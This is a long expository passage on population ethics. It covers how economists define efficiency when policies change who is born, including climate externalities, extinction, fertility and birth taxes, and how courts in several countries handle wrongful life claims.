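Even if dominance from below works, an externality no longer has to cause inefficiency. Suppose Marta, who lives in 2150, loses harvest after harvest to heat caused by earlier emissions. If policy had no effect on who is born, then by the textbook argument, some alternative with lower emissions would give Marta better harvests and leave nobody worse off. But lowering emissions requires people to build different things and take different jobs, so Marta's great-grandparents never meet, and somebody else gets the good harvests. If Marta would rather have her life, heat included, than never have existed, then the low-emissions state does not dominate hers from below. With enough people like Marta, the high-emissions state may well be efficient.

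Switching from preferences to well-being does not help. On one version of the Pareto principle, A is better than B if somebody in B would have more well-being in A and nobody in B would have less. Broome imagines a case where nearly everyone in B is well off and does not exist in A, and nearly everyone in A is badly off. One person exists in both and is better off in A. The other people in B have no level of well-being in A, so they do not have less there, and the principle absurdly ranks A above B. Another version requires everybody in A to have at least as much well-being there as in B. This version may be true, but it applies only if everybody in A also exists in B, so it does not apply when a change of climate policy affects who is born.

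Some victims of climate change have already been conceived, so further emissions cannot change who they are. Lukas Tank argued in 2022 that warming is now advanced enough for harm to these people to justify a rapid end to emissions. In *The burden-sharing implications of the fixed-identity argument in climate ethics*, Corvino (2025) accepts this but points out that it does not settle who should pay. About a third of emissions from fossil fuels and industry came before 1980, and more than 70 percent of the people now alive were conceived since then. If the early emissions helped determine who these people are, they were not made worse off by those emissions and have no ordinary claim to compensation. Corvino concludes that anyone who relies on Tank's argument has to divide the cost of old emissions in another way, such as by ability to pay.

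A regulator could therefore use Tank's argument to set part of a carbon price. That part would reflect losses to people who already exist, but would omit most of the damage done in later centuries.

### Matching people one to one

Since Marta and the person who replaces her are different people, we could try comparing their lives without asking who lives them. On a definition that goes back to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, outcome A dominates outcome B if we can pair each person in A with a person in B so that everyone in A is at least as well off as their partner and somebody is better off. Parfit proposed a similar principle for cases like depletion: if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life.

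Broome objects that well-being depends on both temperament and circumstances. Suppose two people will live in a polluted future, each with a well-being of 5. In the clean future two different people will live, one at 8 and the other, who is miserable by nature, at 2. However we pair people across the two futures, the person at 2 is worse off than their partner, so the clean future does not dominate the polluted one. Yet emissions make life worse for whoever is alive then, and an account of the externality should reflect that. Pairing also requires the two populations to be the same size, and climate policy may change how many people are born.

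Some economists avoid differences in population size by assuming that infinitely many people will live whatever we do. But Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020) explain in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being* that pairing can then give contradictory results. For example, suppose well-being alternates between 1 and 0 along an endless line of people. We can rearrange the line so that the second person is at 1 instead of 0 and every other position is unchanged, because there are always more people at 1 further along. We can also rearrange it so that the first person is at 0 instead of 1 and every other position is unchanged, so pairing makes the same set of lives both better and worse than itself.

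Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber later proposed a definition that treats existing and future people differently. In *Evaluating Climate Policies by the Pareto Principle* (2022), one state dominates another if it does so by the Pareto test for existing people and by a comparison of ranked levels of well-being for future people, with a strict improvement for at least one group. This definition may suit climate policy, but it assumes infinitely many future people in every state, which rules out extinction.

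### Protecting resources instead of people

Broome also treats the two groups differently, but for future people he considers only the goods they consume, not their preferences or well-being. He calls the result constrained efficiency. "Present people" are those who exist in every possible state, including some not yet born, and "future people" are all the others. In the simplest version, which Broome calls crude, state A dominates state B if at least one present person prefers A, no present person prefers B, and future people in total consume at least as much of every good in A as in B. The future people in the two states may differ in number and identity.

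Suppose that with high emissions, future people would consume 100 million tonnes of rice and live with 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. (Everyone lives with the same carbon dioxide, so we count it once rather than once per person.) A switch in investment would give them 95 million tonnes of rice and only 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They might gladly accept less rice for a better climate, but the switch fails the crude test because it provides less of one good.

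Broome therefore allows future people a different mix of goods, as long as the mix is good enough. In the version he develops furthest, a mix is good enough if it could be shared among the future people of the original state so that none of them would prefer what they had before. If 95 million tonnes of rice and a better climate meet that standard, the switch passes.

With this definition, an externality that falls partly on present people again causes inefficiency. Present people can cut emissions for their own benefit, compensate each other, and leave future people the same private goods and a cleaner atmosphere. This holds under any standard for deciding which mixes are good enough, provided that more of everything always counts as good enough. But the lessons about prices and compensation hold only under the standard based on preferences. Broome can prove that every inefficient state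 has an efficient improvement, but only for the crude version. In other versions, a series of improvements might keep getting closer to efficiency without ever reaching it.

He concedes that the repair has serious drawbacks. If future people share 100 million tonnes of rice in both states, but number one billion in one and four billion in the other, each gets 100 kilos in the first and 25 in the second. The definition treats the two states as equivalent in rice. Every future person in the state it ranks as better could therefore be much worse off than anyone in the original. The definition also judges the mix of goods by the preferences of people who may never live, which in practice means by what living people expect those preferences to be. A state could be efficient even though everyone who would live in some other state would prefer that other state.

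Broome mentions that we could instead judge states of the world by their overall value. But this requires a theory that ranks populations of different sizes, and philosophers do not agree on one.

### Applying the definitions to extinction

Broome wrote about greenhouse gas, so applying his definitions to extinction here is an inference. The comparison is between a state in which humanity dies out before anyone else is conceived and one in which it survives. The people alive today exist in both. Later people exist only if humanity survives, and we can assume they would be glad to exist. The definition that pairs people one to one cannot be applied because the numbers differ, but his other definitions give answers.

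| Definition | When does survival dominate extinction? | When does extinction dominate survival? |
|---|---|---|
| From above | When no living person prefers extinction | When at least one living person prefers extinction and none prefers survival |
| From below | When at least one living person prefers survival and none prefers extinction | Never |
| Narrow | When at least one living person prefers survival and none prefers extinction | When at least one living person prefers extinction and none prefers survival |
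| Constrained, with the standard based on preferences | When at least one living person prefers survival and none prefers extinction | Never |

Under constrained efficiency, "present people" now means only those already conceived. The neighbours' daughter will be born next year whatever the couple decides, so she counts as a present person when we judge the couple's choice. But if extinction could happen before she is conceived, she does not exist in every possible state, so she counts as a future person.

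If we start from extinction, future people consume nothing, so any mix of goods satisfies the constraint for them. Only the preferences of living people can then make extinction inefficient. Suppose preventing it would cost some of them $10 billion and the others would pay at most $8 billion to prevent it. The living cannot make a deal among themselves, however many people would have lived. If no other deal is possible, extinction is efficient in this sense and therefore not a market failure, though Leigh called it the ultimate one.

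People born later might supply the missing $2 billion by supporting the people who paid, while their lives overlap. Survival would then dominate extinction, but only because the living could recover their costs. Since the constraint is empty, it would also place no limit on how much the living could take from the people who come after them.

Even more oddly, the crude version implies that survival could not dominate extinction if the survivors' descendants emitted a single tonne of carbon dioxide, even if every living person preferred survival. It includes emissions among the goods and bads it compares, and there are no human emissions after extinction, so even one tonne would be more of that bad than in the extinct world.

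If we start from survival instead, extinction can never dominate, even if everyone alive would prefer it. Extinction leaves nothing to divide among the later people, so they would prefer the food and other goods they would have consumed under survival. This does not make survival better than extinction, because the two states can both be efficient, in which case the definition does not rank them. The result also has little to do with the later people's interest in living, since it would hold even if all their lives were miserable.

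It also depends on Broome's decision to count what future people *consume*. In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, Broome sketches a simpler test that forbids living people to reduce the resources *available* to future generations. Extinction would arguably pass that test if it left every farm and factory intact, even though nobody would be left to use them.

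## Choosing how many children to have: how economists treat the unborn

Some governments pay people to have children, and China limited family size for decades. To judge whether such a policy corrects an inefficiency, economists have to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. The ordinary Pareto test cannot do this, because nobody can find out whether a child who was never born would have preferred to live. *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2007) proposed two extensions of the test, A-efficiency and P-efficiency, which differ in how they treat people who could have been born but were not.

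### Two tests for the same birth

Under A-efficiency (A for "alive"), we compare two outcomes by looking only at the people alive in both, as in what Broome calls narrow dominance. A change is an improvement if it makes at least one of these people better off and none worse off. An outcome is A-efficient if no improvement on it is possible. Under P-efficiency (P for "potential"), we assign a utility to not being born and then apply the usual Pareto test to everybody who could ever be born.

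Suppose a parent has a utility of 10 with or without a child, and the child would have a utility of 5. Only the parent is alive in both outcomes and is equally well off in each, so neither outcome is better under A-efficiency. Under P-efficiency, the answer depends on the utility we assign to not being born. If it is 0, the birth is an improvement because the child gains 5, but if it is 6, staying childless is the improvement because the child would lose 1 by being born. The table adds two cases in which the parent is not indifferent. "Unranked" means that one person prefers the birth and the other does not.

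| Parent without child | Parent with child | A-efficiency | P-efficiency, unborn at 0 | P-efficiency, unborn at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | Childless is better | Unranked | Childless is better |
| 10 | 10 | No difference | Birth is better | Childless is better |
| 10 | 11 | Birth is better | Birth is better | Unranked |

When the parent is indifferent, whether the unborn child bears a cost depends only on the number stipulated for never existing. If that number is 0, a parent who stays childless imposes an external cost of 5 on the child, but if it is 6, being born makes the child worse off. No observation could tell us which number is right. Philosophers who think never existing can be worse for someone argue that existence and non-existence can be compared, whereas an economist using P-efficiency assumes they can. Anyone who agrees with Broome that never existing is neither better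 nor worse for a person will think there is no number to assign.

Counting the unborn does little for them, even when the number is low. In the first row of the table, if we set the number at 0, the child would gain 5 by being born but the parent would lose 1, so the two outcomes are unranked and both are efficient. They would still be unranked if the child stood to gain 5,000, because a change doesn't count as an improvement if it makes anyone alive in both outcomes worse off, and the parent is always alive in both. Likewise, if preventing human extinction would leave one living person slightly worse off, P-efficiency does not rank survival above extinction, even if we assume that trillions of potential people would lose by never being born.

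### Alex and Robin

Both tests require us to decide when a child in one outcome is the same person as a child in another. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt identified potential children by their parents and their place in the birth order, so one might be "the second child of the first child". Pérez-Nievas, Conde-Ruiz and Giménez (2019), in *Efficiency and endogenous fertility*, showed how much depends on the way potential children are identified.

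They describe a couple who would like two children, whom they would name Alex and Robin in order of birth and treat equally. Suppose the couple have only Alex, born in November 2018, who stands to inherit their whole estate of $200,000. If we identify children by birth order, their first child is Alex whenever that child is born. Having Robin as well and dividing the estate equally would cost Alex $100,000, so it is not an improvement. Nor is having no children, because the couple desperately want at least one. Having only Alex may therefore be A-efficient.

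Now suppose we identify children by date of birth. The couple could have had a first child a month earlier or later, and then a second. Neither child would be the Alex born in November 2018, so the parents are the only people alive in both outcomes, and they prefer having two children. The outcome with one heir is therefore no longer A-efficient, even though only our rule for identifying children has changed.

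The case for using birth dates rests on Parfit's point about the timing of conception, though even a date does not fully settle who a child is. One could defend birth order by arguing that the eldest child already exists when the younger ones arrive. Pérez-Nievas and colleagues reply that the test is meant to judge decisions about family size before any of the children are born. This seems right, but it gives parents much power under A-efficiency, because they can always replace a child who has a claim on them with one whose interests the test ignores.

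### Newcomers with almost nothing

Even if we identify children by birth order, A-efficiency has a disturbing consequence. Suppose Dora has a son who earns $100,000 and keeps it all. Raising a daughter as well would cost Dora $30,000. The daughter would also earn $100,000, but she would have to give Dora $95,000 and keep only $5,000. Dora would gain $65,000 and the son would lose nothing. The daughter would much rather have what her brother has, but she is not alive in the original outcome, so her poverty does not count against the change. Under A-efficiency, having the daughter on these terms is an improvement.

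Pérez-Nievas and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a model in which each family descends from one founder. In every A-efficient outcome, the youngest children in each family must use most of their income to serve the founder's preferences instead of their own. If they did not, the founder could do better by having slightly more children and giving them less. How bad this is for the children depends on how many generations of descendants the founder cares about. If people care about their children but not about their grandchildren, or care about no descendants at all, then in every generation from the grandchildren onward some people must live on almost nothing.

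Identifying children by birth date makes the result worse. As long as the founder has enough time to replace all the children with others, only the outcomes the founder would choose are A-efficient. If the founder doesn't care about anyone beyond the children, the grandchildren receive no income and the economy collapses.

These proofs assume that everyone in a generation has the same tastes and abilities, and that the number of children, averaged across many families, can vary by tiny amounts. If each family must instead have a whole number of children, identified by birth order, an outcome in which siblings share equally can be A-efficient even when it is not the founder's favourite. Parents who care about all their descendants would also not want to leave them destitute, though A-efficiency could still require them to leave their children debts. Even so, A-efficiency excludes more than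 merely possible people. Dora's daughter would exist and have a real grievance, but the test does not count it because she would not have existed otherwise.

### Treating siblings alike

P-efficiency can give the daughter some protection. If we set the utility of not being born above what she would get from living on $5,000, the change makes her worse off, so it is no longer an improvement. But the protection depends on the number we choose, and Pérez-Nievas and colleagues ask who should choose it. A number below the utility of any possible life does not protect the daughter. It also makes very high birth rates efficient, since a lower rate would count as a loss for everyone who was then never born.

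They suggest making the number depend on how well off the child's living siblings are. For example, it could equal the utility of the worst-off sibling or the siblings' average utility. An additional child then counts as an improvement only if the child is at least as well off as that sibling or that average, and nobody else loses. Under either version, Dora cannot improve matters by having a daughter who is much poorer than the son she already has.

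This leads to a third test, Millian efficiency, named after the philosopher John Stuart Mill. It compares only outcomes that treat everyone in a generation alike, and it judges how well off a generation is by the utility its members share, however many there are. Such an outcome is Millian efficient if no other makes one generation better off without making another worse off. Pérez-Nievas and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, such an outcome is P-efficient exactly when it is Millian efficient. This holds whether we use the worst-off sibling, the average or any similar rule, and whether we identify children by birth order or birth date. An economist who accepts equal treatment therefore doesn't have to choose between those rules.

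The drawback is that the number assigned to not being born no longer depends on what the unborn child would gain or lose. Suppose the indifferent parent's potential child, who would have a utility of 5, already has a sister. If the sister has 8, not being born also counts as 8, so being born makes the child worse off. If the sister has 4, being born to the same life makes the child better off. Pérez-Nievas and colleagues accept that these numbers might not represent what potential people would prefer. They defend them as principles about when an added life is good for society, and say that any other choice of number is equally questionable.

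That is a reasonable way to think about family size, but a "loss" to the unborn child under such a rule is not evidence that the child is a victim. The rule also doesn't help with extinction, because if a whole generation is missing, its potential members have no living siblings or contemporaries whose utility could be used.

### Is fertility too low?

A neighbour bothered by a factory's pollution can pay the owner to turn off the boiler. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2012), in *Property Rights and Efficiency in OLG Models with Endogenous Fertility*, argue that births can be inefficiently low because a child cannot similarly pay its parents to have it. (OLG stands for "overlapping generations", models in which parents and children are alive at the same time.) Schoonbroodt and Tertilt cite birth rates of 1.4 children per woman in Germany and 1.3 in Italy, well below the level that keeps a population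 stable, and ask whether governments have an economic reason to raise them.

Suppose raising a child would cost a couple $300,000 and the pleasure of having the child would be worth $250,000 to them, so they decide against it. The child would have earned $1 million and would gladly have paid them $100,000 to be born, which would have left the couple $50,000 better off. But the child can't sign a contract before birth and has no reason to sign one afterward. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt call this a missing market. It resembles Arrow's account of an externality, except that one of the two parties would exist only if the deal were made.

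Schoonbroodt and Tertilt consider changing who owns a child's future income as a remedy. The possibilities range from parents owning everything their children earn to children owning their earnings and also being able to claim support from their parents. They represent the law by a minimum transfer from parent to child, which is negative if parents may take some of the child's income. If parents want to give more than the minimum anyway, the outcome is both A-efficient and P-efficient. If parents who care about their children want to give less, too few children are born by either test.

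The proof adds a few children to each family and has them give their parents slightly more than their siblings do. The parents gain and nobody else alive in both outcomes loses, so the original outcome was not A-efficient. To get the same result for P-efficiency, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt assume that being alive is always better than not being born, so that the added children gain as well.

They do not conclude that parents should own their children's wages outright. A government could get the same result by tying each retired person's pension to the number of children they had, or by paying for births through debt and taxes. An ordinary state pension does not solve the problem, because a couple's pension is the same whether or not they raised any of the workers who pay for it.

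Pérez-Nievas (2023), in *Efficiency with endogenous population growth*, objects that this remedy works only by treating the added children worse than their siblings. He interprets the utility of not being born as the lowest utility an added person can have without making society worse off, a threshold similar to the critical level that philosophers and economists use. He assumes that this threshold is at least as high as the utility of the worst-off living person in the same generation. Children who must pay more than their siblings for having been born would normally fall below it, so adding them is no longer an improvement. Many outcomes that Schoonbroodt and Tertilt consider inefficient are then P-efficient, and there is no need to reduce children's rights to their own income.

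The one exception is when every generation leaves too much capital to the next. Each could then pass some resources back to its parents, making the first generation better off and no later one worse off. Pérez-Nievas shows that this cannot happen if, in the long run, raising a child costs more than the child's future wages are worth today. He makes a rough calculation with wages at 60 percent of national income, spending on children at 25 percent, and a return on savings of 6 percent a year. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year, $100,000 spent on raising children produces future wages worth about $92,000 today, so the condition holds. At 2.5 percent growth, the wages are worth about $104,000, so it fails. He also gives examples of outcomes that fail the condition but are still efficient.

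Pérez-Nievas also points out awkward results of the approach he criticises. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt themselves found that if parents regard children only as a consumption good and do not care how their lives go, then in the only efficient outcome the first generation takes all its children's income and the children have no children of their own. Other economists have found that when resources are fixed, A-efficiency and their version of P-efficiency both lead to Malthusian stagnation, where population growth holds down living standards.

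His own assumption also has a drawback. Suppose a couple would be happier with a third child, who would have an excellent life that is slightly worse than anyone else's in that generation. On his view, having the child is not an improvement, even though the parents gain, the siblings lose nothing and the child is glad to be alive. Nor is it a change for the worse, because the parents' gain leaves the two outcomes unranked. So his result shows only that his test gives no grounds for calling low birth rates inefficient, not that low birth rates are good.

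The two sides use much the same model of how families and markets behave. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt treat the unborn as worse off than everyone who lives, while Pérez-Nievas treats them as no worse off than the worst-off person in their generation. This difference determines whether they find the birth rate inefficiently low, and we could not determine which is right from better data on wages or birth rates.

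Other economists rely on what parents want. In *Intergenerational Population Ethics*, Piacquadio (2022) says there is no "reasonable" welfare criterion for comparing outcomes with different numbers of people. He proposes balancing the size of generations against their well-being by respecting parents' fertility preferences.

### A tax on births

People can also have too many children. In the *Supplement to "Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth"* (2007), Golosov, Jones and Tertilt give an example of an economy in which a negative externality leads to too many people. Jon Harford had already shown, in papers from 1997 to 2000, that if people cause externalities, having a child causes one too, even if the government has imposed the right tax on pollution. In *Calculation of a Population Externality* (2015), Bohn and Stuart estimated the size of this externality for greenhouse gases.

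A tax on emissions can make each new person pay for the pollution they cause, but their birth can still leave others worse off. Suppose a country of 100 people limits its emissions to 1,000 tonnes a year. The government sells permits at $50 a tonne and divides the $50,000 equally, so everyone receives $500. If one more person is born and the price stays the same, everyone receives about $495. The newcomer's $495 comes from the other 100 people, who lose about $5 each. Total emissions have not risen, so there is no additional damage to the climate. The others lose because more people share a fixed amount of something valuable.

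Parents consider how another child would affect their own family, but not the small losses to everyone else's children. A price on emissions controls how much people emit, but the number of people sharing the limit is a separate decision that needs its own price. Bohn and Stuart calculate this price as a tax on each birth equal to the present value of the losses that the child and all the child's descendants would impose on others. They also show that the problem would disappear if families could own the income from emissions permits forever. An additional child would then reduce only the inheritance of that family's other children, which the parents would consider. Bohn and Stuart do not rely on this solution because a later government could take the rights away.

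Bohn and Stuart base their main estimate on world trends from 1990 to 2005, when population grew by 1.4 percent a year. They assume that the world must freeze its emissions at their current level to avoid catastrophe, and that cutting emissions by a quarter would cost 3 percent of output. The right tax per child starts at 11 percent of an adult's income and rises over several generations to 21.1 percent. By their calculation, the higher figure is about $10,000 a year for 30 years in the United States, which would raise the annual cost of a child from $13,000 to $23,000. World population peaks at 1.28 times its initial level with the tax and 3.76 times without it.

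These figures depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Long-run tax per child, as a share of an adult's income |
|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 21.1 percent |
| Cutting emissions by a quarter costs 2 percent of output | 18.0 percent |
| Parents care less about how much each child consumes, relative to how many they have | 6.8 percent |
| Population would be stable without any policy | 5.1 percent |
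| Different assumptions about how utility varies with income and family size | 95.7 percent |
| An economy without emissions could still produce 60 percent of normal output | 0 percent |

In the last case, the tax reaches almost 10 percent for a time and then falls towards zero, because population keeps growing and each person's share of the permit revenue shrinks to almost nothing. Estimates without a strict limit on emissions can be far smaller. Bohn and Stuart cite Kelly and Kolstad, who put the total welfare cost of an additional child at $200 to $800. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, likewise argues that a shrinking population would help the environment much less than people generally believe. The main estimate applies poorly to places where birth rates are already well below replacement.

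Bohn and Stuart also leave out the benefits that children bring to people outside their families. A new worker may produce ideas that others can use, and will pay taxes that support other people's parents in old age. Adding these effects could shrink the tax or turn it into a subsidy. Their estimate does not contradict Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's argument for encouraging births, because the two concern different externalities.

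Bohn and Stuart define efficiency as a state in which the people living in a given period cannot be made better off, and they note that this corresponds to A-efficiency. The government in their model maximizes the utility of the adults alive at the time, so a child's well-being counts only because parents care about it. If the tax persuades a couple not to have a child, the calculation includes what the parents miss but nothing for the child's own sake, however good the life would have been.

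The total view would count that life directly and could lead to a very different tax. In the main estimate, for every 100 people alive in the long run with the tax, there would be about 383 without it, each with about 57 percent as much income. Bohn and Stuart consider the smaller population better because living adults, and the descendants they care about, would be richer. Someone who holds the total view would also have to weigh the well-being in the 283 additional lives against the well-being the other 100 people lose by being poorer.

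In this calculation, parents who choose to have a child impose an external cost on others, because the child's share of a limited resource leaves less for everyone else. The victims exist alongside the child, so a regulator can price their loss without deciding whether never being born is bad for anyone. A couple who stay childless impose no such cost, and if nobody had children, there would be none at all. Leigh's claim about extinction requires an external cost in the opposite direction, imposed by the living on the people they prevent from existing.

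## Lawsuits over being born: how courts compare a life with no life

A judge sometimes has to compare existing with never existing, unlike an economist setting a tax on births. In a wrongful life claim, a disabled child sues a doctor or other professional whose negligence led to the child's birth. Typically, the parents would have ended the pregnancy or never conceived if the doctor had warned them of a risk. The doctor did not cause the disability, and in most of these cases nobody could have given this particular child a healthy life.

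The parents may have their own claim, which lawyers call wrongful birth. This claim is much easier to understand, because the parents exist whether or not the doctor is careful. If they spend $60,000 a year on care they would not otherwise have needed, they are $60,000 a year worse off.

The child's difficulty comes from the way courts measure compensation. In 1880 the British judge Lord Blackburn defined damages as the sum that would put injured people in the position they would have been in without the wrong. If a driver breaks a cyclist's leg and the cyclist's annual income falls from $50,000 to $35,000, the loss is $15,000 a year, plus something for the pain. Without the wrong, a child with a wrongful life claim would never have existed. The child would have to prove that never existing would have been better, and a court would have to put a price on the difference. If Broome is right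 that existing is never better or worse for a person than not existing, there is no such difference.

In *Harriton v Stephens* (2006), decided by the High Court of Australia, Justice Michael Kirby objected to the name "wrongful life". He pointed out that claimants in these cases do not ask for their lives to end, and that they complain about present suffering caused by negligence, not about existence itself. But to win under the usual measure of damages, they still have to show that they have lost something.

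### Two mothers with rubella

Rubella, or German measles, can severely damage a fetus. In the English case *McKay v Essex Area Health Authority* (1982), the defendants misread a pregnant woman's blood tests and so did not warn her properly about the infection. Her daughter was born disabled in 1975 and later sued, arguing that her mother would have had an abortion if she had known.

The Court of Appeal dismissed the claim without a trial. The High Court of Justice's *Toombes v Mitchell* (2020) identifies two main grounds. First, the only duty the defendants could have owed the child was to abort her or give her mother the opportunity to have an abortion, and the judges thought such a duty incompatible with the sanctity of life. Second, the judges could not calculate damages without putting a value on non-existence. Lord Justice Stephenson, one of the judges, also feared claims over trivial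 abnormalities and claims against mothers who had decided not to abort.

The facts of *Harriton* were similar. Olga Harriton had a fever and a rash in August 1980 and suspected rubella, but her doctor told her it was not the cause. Her daughter Alexia was born blind and deaf, with severe physical and intellectual disabilities, and will need constant care for life. For the purposes of the case, both sides agreed that the doctor had been negligent and that Harriton would have ended the pregnancy with proper advice. Alexia still lost, by six judges to one.

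Justice Susan Crennan, who wrote the main judgment, held that someone who sues for negligence must prove a loss, and that no evidence could prove the loss claimed here. She distinguished this from the difficulty of valuing pain in money. Jurors may struggle to put a figure on a broken leg, but they know it is worse than a sound one, whereas nobody has experienced not existing and so nobody can compare it with life. Separately, Crennan found it repugnant to suggest that a disabled person would have been better off never being born.

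Kirby replied that judges already compare existence with non-existence when they allow doctors to stop treating a severely disabled newborn. Crennan answered that those judges use evidence to choose between two courses of treatment, and that nobody has to prove the child is worse off than if it did not exist. Her answer seems stronger, because stopping treatment shortens a life that has already begun. The judges are therefore comparing a shorter life with a longer one, not with never having lived.

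Some courts reject these claims on the ground that life is always preferable to non-existence. Kirby's stronger point was that these courts have made the comparison themselves, so they cannot also call it impossible. He added that many people would think non-existence preferable for an infant who could feel only unrelenting pain during a very short life.

He also gave an example of courts abandoning an impossible comparison. English sex discrimination law required judges to ask whether an employer had treated a woman less favourably than a man in similar circumstances. In 1980 a judge ruled that women dismissed for being pregnant had no claim, because there was no pregnant man to compare them with. Later judges rejected this result as unfair and stopped insisting on a strict comparison. Stretton (2006), in *Harriton v Stephens; Waller v James*, likewise argued that the majority's reasons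 for rejecting Alexia's claim were unjustified. The pregnancy analogy suggests that courts could compensate children like Alexia if they wanted to, but it does not show that these children are worse off than if they had never existed.

Kirby would have awarded damages for Alexia's pain as well as her expenses. Her parents had not sued and it was too late, so the family recovered nothing from the doctor.

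### Paying only the extra costs

California's judges found a way to award money without deciding whether the child was worse off for having been born. In September 1976 a hearing specialist told the Turpin family's paediatrician that their daughter Hope had normal hearing, but she was completely deaf from a hereditary condition. Before her parents learned this, they conceived a second daughter, Joy, who was born with the same deafness. They said they would not have conceived Joy if they had known of Hope's condition.

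An earlier California case, *Curlender v. Bio-Science Laboratories* (1980), seemed to favour Joy. A laboratory had allegedly tested a couple negligently for Tay-Sachs disease, which is fatal in childhood, and their daughter was born with it. The appeal court allowed her to claim for her pain and said there was no need to consider that she might otherwise never have existed.

In *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982), the Supreme Court of California rejected this reasoning. A careful specialist would not have given Joy a life with normal hearing, so measuring her loss against such a life would ignore what the negligence had changed. The judges refused to say that life is always better than non-existence, but they thought no jury could rationally decide whether Joy had been injured by being born. They also thought a jury could not put a price on the injury, because the same negligence had given her the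 capacity for love and pleasure as well as suffering.

The court nevertheless allowed Joy to claim the extra cost of teaching, training and hearing equipment. Her parents could recover this cost while she was a child and Joy could recover it as an adult, but she would get nothing for the experience of being deaf. The judges noted that these costs are easy to measure, and that it would be odd if a child's care depended on whether the parents were available to sue. They also wanted to deter negligence.

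When a negligent act both harms and benefits someone, California law reduces the damages to account for the benefit only if it affects the same interest as the harm. The pleasure of being alive could therefore reduce an award for Joy's suffering, but not an award for her equipment. This lets a court award the cost of the equipment without deciding whether her life as a whole is better or worse than no life.

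Justice Stanley Mosk, who dissented, thought it inconsistent to award expenses but refuse damages for pain caused by the same wrong. His criticism is fair if the payment is meant to put Joy where she would have been without the negligence, since she would then have had neither expenses nor pain. The majority thought a jury would be very unlikely to find that being deaf was worse than never being born, so Joy could recover money although she was probably not worse off for existing. Her award works more like a price on careless testing, set at the amount the carelessness adds to someone's expenses.

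The Supreme Court of the Netherlands went further in the Kelly case (2005). A midwife knew of a chromosomal disorder in the father's family but did not arrange further investigation, and Kelly was born with severe physical and mental disabilities. The court allowed Kelly to recover damages for her suffering as well as her financial costs, although it denied that she had any right to be aborted. It held that judges could estimate damage they could not calculate exactly. The purpose of the award was to make Kelly's life easier, so it did not imply that her life was worth less than no life.

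### Comparing the child with someone healthy

Israel's judges first allowed wrongful life claims in *Zeitsov v. Katz* (1986), but the majority disagreed about what the damage was. Deputy President Miriam Ben-Porat compared the child's life with non-existence, and thought a claim should succeed only in rare cases where society would agree that it was better not to be born. Justice Aharon Barak compared the child's life with a life without the disability, so a child with a milder disability could claim too. Lower courts applied the two approaches inconsistently. *The dialectics of wrongful life and wrongful birth claims in Israel* describes how claims spread to milder disabilities over the following decades.

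In *Hammer v. Amit* (2012), seven judges of the Supreme Court of Israel rejected both approaches and abolished the child's claim. Justice Eliezer Rivlin wrote that Ben-Porat's approach required courts to find that a person would be better off never existing, which they could not know and should not declare. Barak's approach avoided this problem but made doctors liable for disabilities they had not caused. Rivlin also objected to describing a disabled person's life as damage.

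The judges still wanted someone to pay for the child's care, so they expanded the parents' claim. Parents can now recover the extra lifetime costs of the child's disability, and often ordinary living costs too, minus the child's likely earnings. The reversal therefore changed who sues more than what the money is for. The Israel Bar Association had warned that without a claim of their own, children might get nothing if their parents misused the money or gave them up for adoption.

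English courts still use something like Barak's comparison when the negligence came before conception. Evie Toombes's mother saw her doctor in February 2001, before she conceived. Both sides accepted, for a preliminary hearing, that the doctor failed to warn her that folic acid helps prevent spinal defects. With proper advice, she would have taken folic acid for several weeks before conceiving, and would have had a different, healthy child. Instead she conceived Evie, who was born with a damaged spinal cord.

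This case closely resembles Parfit's programme that advises women to delay conception, but here a court had to decide whether the child could claim. Mrs Justice Lambert ruled that Evie could sue for her disability as an ordinary personal injury, even though Evie would not have existed if the doctor had been careful. The *Congenital Disabilities (Civil Liability) Act 1976* covers events before conception that affect a parent's ability to have a healthy child, and Lambert found that it did not require Evie to show that she would have been born anyway.

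But Lambert also said that a child with an inherited disorder could not sue over negligent genetic advice if the parents could not have conceived a healthy child in any circumstances. Joy Turpin would therefore probably lose in England. Neither Evie nor Joy could have had a life without her disability, but Evie's mother could have had a different, healthy child. Evie's claim depends on the healthy life that this sibling would have had, yet the High Court of Justice described the damage as Evie's.

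### The law today

The English Act prevents claims like McKay's for anyone born after it came into force on 22 July 1976. A later amendment lets children sue over negligence in choosing embryos for fertility treatment, although a different embryo would have produced a different child. In the United States, Kirby counted decisions against wrongful life claims in 24 states, while the highest courts of California, New Jersey and Washington allowed claims for extra costs.

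| Place | Can the child sue? | Can the parents sue? |
|---|---|---|
| England | Not if the complaint is that the mother would have ended the pregnancy, but sometimes if the negligence came before conception or during embryo selection | Yes, for the extra costs of the disability |
| California | Yes, for extra costs only | Yes |
| Australia | No | Yes, though some states limit what they can recover |
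| Netherlands | Yes, for costs and suffering | Yes |
| Israel | No, since 2012 | Yes, for costs over the child's whole life |

### Why nobody sues for never being born

The claimants in these cases all exist, and they complain about something that came with existing. The opposite complaint would be about missing out on a happy life, and no court will ever hear it because a child who was never conceived cannot sue.

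One explanation for the lack of lawsuits on behalf of unconceived children is that a lawsuit needs a plaintiff, and compensation has to go to somebody. Even when a doctor injures a fetus, the High Court of Australia noted, the child can sue only after being born. If this explanation is right, the lack of lawsuits is not evidence about whether an unconceived child has lost anything. The judges' own position supports this explanation. They say they cannot know that non-existence is better than a life with severe disabilities, and if so, they cannot know that it is worse than a happy life either.

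Even if a legislature appointed a lawyer to sue on behalf of the happy child, the claim would face other obstacles. In Australia it would fail, as Alexia Harriton's did, because it would require a comparison with non-existence. In California there would be no expenses to repay. Barak's approach would not help, because it measures how far a disabled life falls short of a healthy one, and this child has no life. Ben-Porat's approach is the most promising, because it ranks living against not living. But a court could accept that a terrible life is worse for the person living it than never existing, and still deny that anything is worse for someone who never exists.

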